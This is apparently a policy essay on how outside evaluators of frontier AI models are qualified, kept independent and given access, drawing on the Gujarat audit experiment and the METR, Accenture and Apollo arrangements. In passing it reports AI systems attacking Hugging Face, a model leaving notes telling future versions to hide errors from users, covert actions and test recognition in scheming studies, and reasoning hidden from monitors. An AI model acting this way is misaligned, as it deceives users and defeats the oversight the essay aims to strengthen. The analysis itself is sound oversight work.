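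AB 1405 requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills for it, including any specialised expertise. It treats licensed accountants as meeting this requirement if they follow their own professional standards, which also cover competence. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry, but the accountancy board, rather than a body that knows about frontier models, investigates complaints against accountants.

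The law would cover only some of the work that the Accord's signatories might commission, because it would apply only to audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law. Another California law already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of the controls in that framework would probably be covered. An evaluation that only measured how well Heron breaks into computers probably wouldn't be.

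SB 813 comes closer to a real test of competence. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, and must write procedures for suspending an organisation whose competence comes into doubt. But developers don't have to hire a designated organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, described the law as a voluntary framework.

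The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analysed a draft of the bill under which a state commission would have published standards for auditors. The legislature dropped the commission before the governor signed the bill, but GovBuddy's own summary of the law, placed above the statute, still says a commission would oversee AI development. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, so Fathom writes about the need for qualified evaluators having helped design one way to meet that need.

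### What accreditation can prove

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells assurance services, argued in Fortune in November 2026 that AI companies should draw on the standards for competence, independence and quality that the assurance profession has spent decades building in finance, cybersecurity and privacy. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and conflicts of interest, and independent quality review. Where appropriate, she would add accreditation, which is formal recognition by an outside body that an evaluator is competent and impartial.

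Desai also wrote that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. This makes her argument more credible, because her firm would profit most from a rule that required only accreditation. As a sign of progress, she cited a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a service provider's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical testing of AI agents. The offering would help a business choose an agent to buy, but it doesn't follow that the same assessors could judge whether a new frontier model helps people make weapons.

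Accreditation is usually based on standards from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditing half of the job by setting requirements for firms that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for handling AI. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, is closer to the testing half. It requires accredited laboratories to use methods that suit their purpose, but it is harder to establish that a method is suitable when experts haven't agreed on one.

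Suppose two accredited laboratories test Heron. The first gives it ten minutes for each break-in and counts 14 successes, while the second gives it a day and counts 30. Both follow their written procedures and keep perfect records, so an inspector who checked the procedures could approve both. Northlight would have a strong reason to hire the first.

The California Chamber of Commerce made a version of this objection to an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative Laura Bennett called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The Chamber speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits. On the other side, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI auditors to accountants who audit financial statements. His comparison supports having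 outside auditors, but it doesn't resolve Bennett's objection, because accountants work from detailed rules about what a correct statement contains.

The signed law does not solve this problem. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Legislators also removed a requirement to describe protocols in enough detail for a third party to assess them against industry standards. Auditors now only have to refer to the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy.

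Accreditation is still useful for auditing, which has established rules for evidence, sampling and quality review. A record of difficult evaluations that other experts can inspect is better evidence of competence in testing. An evaluator that has found serious problems and published how it found them has demonstrated skill in a way that a certificate can't.

### Government institutes as evaluators

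The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models and don't depend on fees from the companies they examine. They can also draw on government specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, some of whose knowledge is secret, while a private evaluator may not know which questions would reveal the most. Developers work with these bodies. For example, UK AISI took part in the evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, alongside the research group Apollo Research.

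Governments can also share methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) connects bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and in July it published best practices for third-party evaluators. A common method would make it harder for Northlight to choose a laboratory because its test is the shortest.

But an institute depends on developers for access wherever testing is voluntary, as it is under the US scheme of June 2026. A developer that dislikes one report can be slower to share its next model. Institutes also depend on ministers for their budgets and missions. The international network, for example, used to call itself a network of AI safety institutes and has since refocused on the science of measurement. The new focus may well produce better tests, but it shows that politicians can change an institute's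 mission.

Government evaluators have to ration their work too. A paper by the French institute, summarised by UK AISI, discusses evaluation with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. Its first recommendation is to work out which results matter for a decision. If Northlight's evaluators have one week left, they should spend it on the break-in tests near the threshold and skip any test whose result wouldn't change the release decision.

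The Accord's wording doesn't exclude a government institute as the outside evaluator. The institute would have to agree, though, and if it only tested the model, the company would still need someone else to audit its internal controls.

### How many evaluators six companies would need

Even a perfect definition of competence won't help if too few people meet it. The following estimate uses invented but fairly modest assumptions.

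- Each of the six signatories has four major releases a year, which makes 24.
- Each release needs tests in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and alignment.
- Three testers spend four weeks on each area. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.
- Each company has one audit of its controls a year, which takes four auditors eight weeks.
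- A full-time evaluator works 44 weeks a year.

Testing then takes 24 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 864 evaluator-weeks, and the audits take 6 × 4 × 8 = 192. The total is 1,056 evaluator-weeks, the work of 24 full-time evaluators. If evaluators spend half their time developing new tests and studying new models, the six companies need 48 evaluators.

Timing makes this harder. Each release occupies nine testers for four weeks, so if four companies release models in the same month, they need 36 testers at once. Evaluators would be idle in some months and overbooked in others, and an overbooked evaluator is likely to shorten its tests.

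The answer also depends heavily on how thorough the work is. METR's exercise on Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks. One such exercise for each of the 24 releases would take 72 evaluator-weeks, or less than two full-time people, and a company could truthfully describe that as outside evaluation. Placing six people inside every signatory, as METR has done at Anthropic, would take 36 people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that even "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

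Computing power adds to the cost. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reported that METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, which raises a question about METR's independence. If each of the 24 releases needed the same amount, the cost would be $9.6 million a year, though a routine evaluation could need much less or much more than an incident investigation. For comparison, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

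Six of the largest AI companies could afford all of this, but experienced people are scarce, and spending more can't produce them by 31 December. It could within a few years, if evaluators expect steady work and can hire and train ahead of demand. interface used this argument to support requiring outside assessment by default. In the meantime, a company that can't find enough qualified people could start with a narrow evaluation and disclose what nobody examined.

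### Wording that would close the gap

A company could add the clause below to its pledge. The minimum experience applies to the people who lead the work, so a new firm can qualify by hiring people who have it. The exact numbers matter less than having numbers that outsiders can check.

> Before each major release, we will appoint evaluators who together can test the model and audit our controls. The lead tester for each risk area will have led at least two evaluations of frontier models in that area in the past three years. The lead auditor will have led at least three audits under a recognised assurance standard. At least 20 business days before the release, we will publish the evaluators' names, their relevant experience, the area each will examine and any area that nobody will examine. Each evaluator will state in its report whether it had enough skill, staff and time. It will also state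 which techniques it used to get the model's best performance and to detect whether the model recognised the test. If we can't find a qualified evaluator for an area after a public call of 20 business days, we will publish the call and its terms. We will then apply the safeguards that our framework requires above the risk threshold for that area until a qualified evaluator has finished its work.

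## Whether the evaluator is independent of the company

A competent evaluator can find a problem and still have a reason to play it down. Suppose Northlight's tester notices the 36 software crashes among Heron's failed break-ins. Reporting them would probably put Heron over the risk threshold, and Northlight would lose a lot of sales. If the tester reported only "14 successes out of 100", readers would have no way to know about the crashes.

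NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies. The Accord does not define "independent". In an announcement, the word may mean only that the evaluator is a separate organisation, which could still depend on the company in at least four ways.

### Four ways to depend on a company

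A company may select its own evaluator. Reuters reported that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI doing this. Selection can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest, because Northlight can hire the laboratory with the shortest test. To judge independence, a reader can ask who made the final choice of evaluator and whether the company could have dropped the evaluator before it reported.

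If the company also pays the evaluator, the test of independence is what share of the evaluator's income comes from the company and whether any payment depends on the findings. Free computing power and model access count as income, since the evaluator would otherwise have to buy them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on regular contracts from one developer.

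An evaluator's other business with the company can matter more than the evaluation fee. If Northlight pays a firm $2 million for an evaluation and $50 million for consulting, the firm has $52 million to lose. Koivula and Tlaie gave the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also noted that assessors who used to work for AI companies may own shares they can't sell yet, and that others may hope to work for one later. A reader should ask what the evaluator, its owners and the people on the project sell to the company, buy from it or own in it.

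Finally, the company may be able to deny the evaluator future access. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry about publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Even an evaluator that charges nothing has a similar worry, because it needs the company's permission to study unreleased models. An evaluator is not independent if the company can shut it out next year without giving a reason that anyone else can check.

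An evaluator that fails one of these tests may still write an honest report, but readers then have to rely on its integrity, which they usually can't judge.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these arrangements change what auditors report comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

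The system had respectable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the pollution readings, so presumably some auditors didn't take all the readings.

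The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called back-checks.
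- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Even a 20% chance of a check can deter an auditor from inventing readings. If each reading independently has that chance of being repeated, there is about an 89% chance that somebody will repeat at least one of ten invented readings.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report false compliance, a fall of about 80%. They also reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than under the old rules.

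Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that couldn't choose or pay them than at plants that could. So the difference doesn't seem to come from honest auditors ending up in one group.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for large violations, and plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports.

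The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also cautioned that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What carries over to AI

Under the Accord, a company can choose and pay its evaluator, as Gujarat plants did. An AI evaluator that wants another contract has the same reason to be lenient, so random assignment and central payment should help here too. The study also suggests that certification and a three-year limit aren't enough on their own, since Gujarat already had both.

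Back-checks are harder to apply to AI because they need an agreed measure. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a laboratory can settle most disputes. Some AI tests come close to this. If a second evaluator repeated a random 20 of Heron's 100 break-in attempts and read the logs, it would find about seven of the 36 crashes on average. But chance complicates the comparison, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would usually succeed between zero and six times in 20 attempts. Only a large gap between the two evaluators would suggest a careless or dishonest report.

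But many important findings are judgements. One expert may conclude that Northlight's safeguards are adequate and another that they aren't, with no measurement to settle who is right. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a back-check by a second expert, they would have a reason to guess what that expert would think, and an evaluator with an unusual but correct worry might not report it. Paying evaluators for accuracy is therefore better suited to counts and measurements, and judgements are better checked through a second expert's written review.

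The Accord also has no sanction comparable to those of Gujarat's regulator, which could close a plant and cut off its water and electricity. Better reports might therefore change AI companies' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

Random assignment would also be harder because the pool is much smaller, with only six signatories and a handful of experienced evaluators. An evaluator that moves to a new developer may need months to learn its systems.

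### METR

METR is less financially dependent on AI companies than most evaluators. Donations fund it, and AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR told CNBC that OpenAI did not pay it to investigate how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. It did accept the free computing credits described earlier, and it acknowledges on its website that several developers have given it model access and tokens, the units in which companies bill for model use.

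METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compared this with METR's total contributions in 2024, which were $13.6 million according to its tax filing. The comparison probably exaggerates the growth in METR's yearly income, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. Still, an evaluator with that much money promised can keep operating if it loses one developer's goodwill.

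David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that an Anthropic stake donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, indirectly helps fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the allegation but hadn't checked it. Moskovitz said his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the grant-makers Bass named, wrote that the shares hadn't gone to his organisation.

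Even if the money flows as Bass describes, that doesn't show that a donor influenced a report. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is also hard to reconcile with the idea that METR is captured, though one critical review can't settle whether it is independent. METR could help by publishing how much of its income comes from donors with large holdings in the companies it evaluates, and whether those donors have any say in its work.

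METR also has personal and working ties to the developers. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reported that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is partly because METR needs skilled testers, and few people learn to test frontier models anywhere else. Some METR researchers also collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, but according to Clubic, they can't see the embedded team's work. METR has a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it couldn't mitigate.

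METR's independence is weakest on selection and future access. Anthropic chose METR, and the Accord would let Anthropic choose another evaluator next year. METR has worked with at least five developers, so losing one wouldn't end its work. But if it angered several of them, it would have few unreleased models to test, even though it would still have plenty of money.

### Accenture and Hugging Face

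Accenture, which owns Faculty, has a more obvious conflict of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and acknowledged in the same announcement that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources".

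Accenture is also a customer of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it could lose sales if its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe. Anthropic argued that this experience is useful because Accenture knows how businesses use AI. That is a good reason to ask for Accenture's advice but a weaker reason to rely on its verdict. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, but the managers who run the partnership might be less willing to risk it.

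On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. AFP reported that they wrote that an evaluator shouldn't be owned or governed by AI companies or have "other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business. METR appears to meet all the conditions, but none of them covers who picks the evaluator or who can end its access.

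Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described early discussions with Hugging Face, which is still only a candidate, and didn't specify what it would evaluate. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The purchase would therefore make Hugging Face's owner both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it.

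Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Hugging Face might technically meet that condition because Nvidia, as its owner, would hold the shares, but the reason for the rule also applies to an evaluator's owner. Hugging Face couldn't be a third-party evaluator of Nvidia, since Nvidia would control it. It may also have reason to judge OpenAI harshly, because OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

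| Test | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Hugging Face, if Anthropic appoints it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Donors, with free model access from developers | Anthropic | Not announced |
| What other ties exist? | Other research projects, former developer staff, disputed donor links | Large customer, joint investment plans | Nvidia as future owner |
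| Can Anthropic withdraw future access? | Yes, as far as the Accord is concerned | Yes, as far as the Accord is concerned | Yes, as far as the Accord is concerned |

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the company's staff, who know which records matter and which test results look odd. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

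Each of the three said OpenAI had given them a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

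OpenAI said an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026), it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had written in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were about safety warnings or speaking out. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to the contact with METR. The Wall Street Journal's first report, as quoted by the blog thezvi, cited unnamed people who said OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

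In these October statements, OpenAI didn't reveal what information the three had mishandled, who received it or which rule they had broken. The public also doesn't know whether OpenAI had given Korbak written limits for his work with METR, or whether it treated other employees who did similar things the same way. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for silence, since employers usually keep such matters private. But outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether this was retaliation or a justified response to serious misconduct.

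Either way, the dismissals can weaken an evaluation. Suppose an engineer at Northlight knows that the test software crashed 36 times. When the evaluator asks for the results, she hands over a file that lists 86 failures. If she feels safe, she also mentions the crashes. If she has just watched security staff escort a colleague out after he talked to evaluators, she may answer only the question she was asked. Her answer would be true, but the evaluator would have no way to tell from it that anything was missing.

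The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI needs limits because an employee who passes model secrets to an outsider can do real harm, even with good intentions. Written limits would protect those secrets and tell staff what they may safely discuss. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and publishing such rules would be a simple way to show it.

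### Remedies and their costs

Pooled funding breaks the direct link between the company and the evaluator's fee. Koivula and Tlaie pointed to an early model in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, now a well-known name in safety inspection. Insuring the boilers gave it a reason to inspect them carefully, since it might have to pay if it passed a bad one that later exploded.

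Money shouldn't be the main obstacle for the Accord's signatories. The earlier estimate was 48 evaluators and $9.6 million a year in computing. If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year with overheads, the pool needs $33.6 million a year, or $5.6 million from each of the six companies. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, about six times the pool's annual cost. Governance is harder, because evaluators might learn to go easy on all six companies if those companies jointly controlled the pool, so somebody else would have to run it.

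Companies would no longer choose their own evaluators if a third body assigned them, such as a government institute or an organisation that no developer controls. A random draw could produce poor matches, such as a biosecurity group sent to test for cyberattacks. The body could avoid this by keeping a separate list of evaluators for each subject and letting a company object to a candidate for stated reasons, such as a security risk. In the meantime, each company's independent directors could choose the evaluator instead of its managers. That would be an improvement, although the directors still have a duty to the company.

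Rotation limits how close an evaluator can become to the company, which matters for embedded evaluators because they share an office with the people they assess. A new evaluator may also discover what the previous one missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reports. In the United States, according to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002. Congress didn't adopt it. Each change of evaluator also loses knowledge, though a company could reduce the loss by overlapping the old and new teams for a few months.

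Disclosing the evaluator's ties to the company is the easiest remedy and could start immediately. It lets readers discount a report or demand a second opinion, though it doesn't remove a conflict. The disclosure should include amounts, because "has a commercial relationship" could describe a $20 subscription or a $50 million contract.

Legal protection helps researchers the company did not select. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Without such a promise, a researcher who tests whether Heron will help with an attack may violate Northlight's terms of use and lose access. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues also proposed standard flaw reports, clear rules for researchers and a way to send each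 report to every affected developer.

The obvious risk of a safe harbour is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Developers can limit this by protecting only people who follow published rules, and by letting a university or non-profit vet researchers. A safe harbour also covers less than an embedded evaluation, because outside researchers mostly test models that the public can already use. And it wouldn't have protected the three OpenAI employees, who needed protection as staff.

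### Wording that would close the gap

The clause below assumes that a suitable outside body exists. Until one does, a company could give the body's tasks to its independent directors and say so publicly.

> A body that no AI developer controls will choose our evaluator from a published list of qualified candidates. We may object to a candidate only in writing and with reasons, and the body may overrule us. We will pay a fee fixed in advance into a fund that the body manages, and no payment will depend on the findings. We won't accept an evaluator if it or its owner holds shares in us or does significant business with us beyond the evaluation. Before work starts, the evaluator will publish all financial ties, with amounts, between us and its owners, major donors and project staff. It will serve for three years, and we may end its access early only if the body confirms a serious breach of security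 or confidentiality. We will publish rules on what our staff may tell the evaluator, and we won't punish anyone for following them in good faith. If we dismiss an employee who worked with the evaluator in the past year, the body may examine our reasons in confidence and publish whether it found retaliation. We won't sue outside safety researchers or suspend their accounts if they follow our published research rules.

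## What the evaluator may see and publish

Even an evaluator that Northlight can't choose, pay or dismiss has to ask Northlight for the logs that record Heron's crashes. If Northlight hands over only a table of scores, the evaluator won't find the crashes, however skilled it is. If Northlight hands over the logs but can strike them from the report, the public won't learn about the crashes. So a pledge has to settle both what the evaluator may see and what it may publish.

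The Accord does not settle what evaluators may see or what they may publish. The best evidence of what companies will accept comes from the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with particular evaluators in October and November 2026. Their chief executives had promised on 12 September to let outsiders work inside the companies.

### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems that deeper access would reveal. It says auditors should also be able to examine the model's internal workings and information about how the developer built it and uses it.

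With ordinary access to a finished model, an evaluator can prove that a weakness exists, as Northlight's red team did, but can't establish that Heron behaves well when nobody is testing it. OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem when they trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In one model, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

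An evaluator can use a version without safeguards to test for skills that refusals would hide. Heron failed 50 of its break-in attempts for reasons other than a crash. Suppose 20 of those failures were refusals. An evaluator with only the public version can't tell whether Heron had the skill to succeed at those 20. A version that doesn't refuse would attempt them all, so the evaluator could use it to estimate what somebody could do after stealing Heron or getting around its refusals. The evaluator still needs the public version to test how hard the refusals are to get around.

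A model's internals and training information can show how it came to behave as it does. If a model lets people switch it off during a test, it may be obedient in general, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has said that only such data can show which explanation is right, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Training records can also reveal behaviour that the finished model might not repeat. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But even perfect training records wouldn't show whether Northlight's staff review flags on time, or whether a manager overruled a warning.

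An evaluator needs access to company documents and staff, partly so it can check the company's reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it saw answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

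Documents can't establish how a model behaves, and a company that picks the documents can leave out awkward ones. Interviews help evaluators find these gaps because staff "tell you what you're missing," as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Why short tests produce weak clean results

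Too little time hinders an evaluator as much as missing files do. Northlight's red team found the split-up attack on its ninth day, so with a five-day contract it would have reported no serious weakness.

Suppose that before the test, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular weakness exists, and that if it does, a red team has a 10% chance of finding it each day. The reader should then update on a clean result as follows.

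| Days of testing | Chance of finding the weakness, if it exists | Chance that it exists, after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

Two days of testing without finding a problem barely change the reader's mind, but twenty days, the period the EU Code gives for most evaluations, change it a lot. The real difference is probably smaller, because a team tries its best ideas early and learns less from later days.

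METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The scores were therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what the models could do.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had a similar problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that three outside researchers started with two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. The researchers still learned a good deal about the attack,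 but they may have missed something in the records.

The version the evaluator gets also matters. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in development. Starting early gives evaluators more time, but if the developer keeps training the model afterwards, somebody has to repeat at least the most important tests on the version it releases.

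### Stating how much confidence the access supports

Few customers will work through all this for every report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a shorthand of four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now leads an institute that promotes frontier AI audits.

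The levels describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, whatever it is. A dangerous model could fail an AAL-4 audit. If Northlight's evaluator spent two weeks querying Heron and read only the documents Northlight selected, its report belongs near the bottom of the scale even if it found no problems. A customer who saw the low level would know that the clean result depends partly on Northlight's honesty.

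A single level for a whole company could mislead, since an evaluator may have excellent access to the model and almost none to the monitoring system. Giving a level for each main conclusion would be safer.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic describes METR's access as "employee-like". In its post of 15 October, Anthropic said it can't publish all the information behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

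The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). This approaches employee-level access, meaning access to tools, documents and staff similar to that of the company's own risk assessors.

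Reuters reported three exclusions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's technical design). Excluding architecture could matter for safety. Suppose Northlight redesigned Heron so that it did more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitoring that relies on the written reasoning would catch less, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not understand why.

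Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. If Northlight had such an agreement and redacted the 36 crashes, its evaluator could write that the missing passage would change how people read the score of 14. That would tell readers not to rely on the score, even though they wouldn't know about the crashes.

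For a review in October 2025, METR saw Anthropic's report on sabotage risks with and without the redactions, and found them justified on balance (METR, 2025). Because METR accepted those redactions, an objection from it now would be more believable.

The publication terms also improve on those METR accepted earlier in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Each developer then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI tried to keep significant control over publication in the autumn too, according to Reuters. It cited a person who said that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

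METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers:

- Tier one: Evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- Tier two: Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Tier three: Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to tier two. METR is in this tier.

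So Anthropic's evaluators cannot publish freely. The approval rule also makes a favourable tier-one report less informative. If Northlight commissioned four such reviews and approved only the two favourable ones, the public would see no unfavourable reviews. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current one.

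Сизов reported that Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but a bank examiner represents an authority that can demand records, while METR has to rely on its agreement with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in a post titled "Our first phase of embedded assessments". OpenAI promised the four firms "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, and each evaluator gets a different selection.

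Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it or on its successors. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo gets relevant training data, checkpoints and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. This access is well suited to the claims, which are hard to check from outside.

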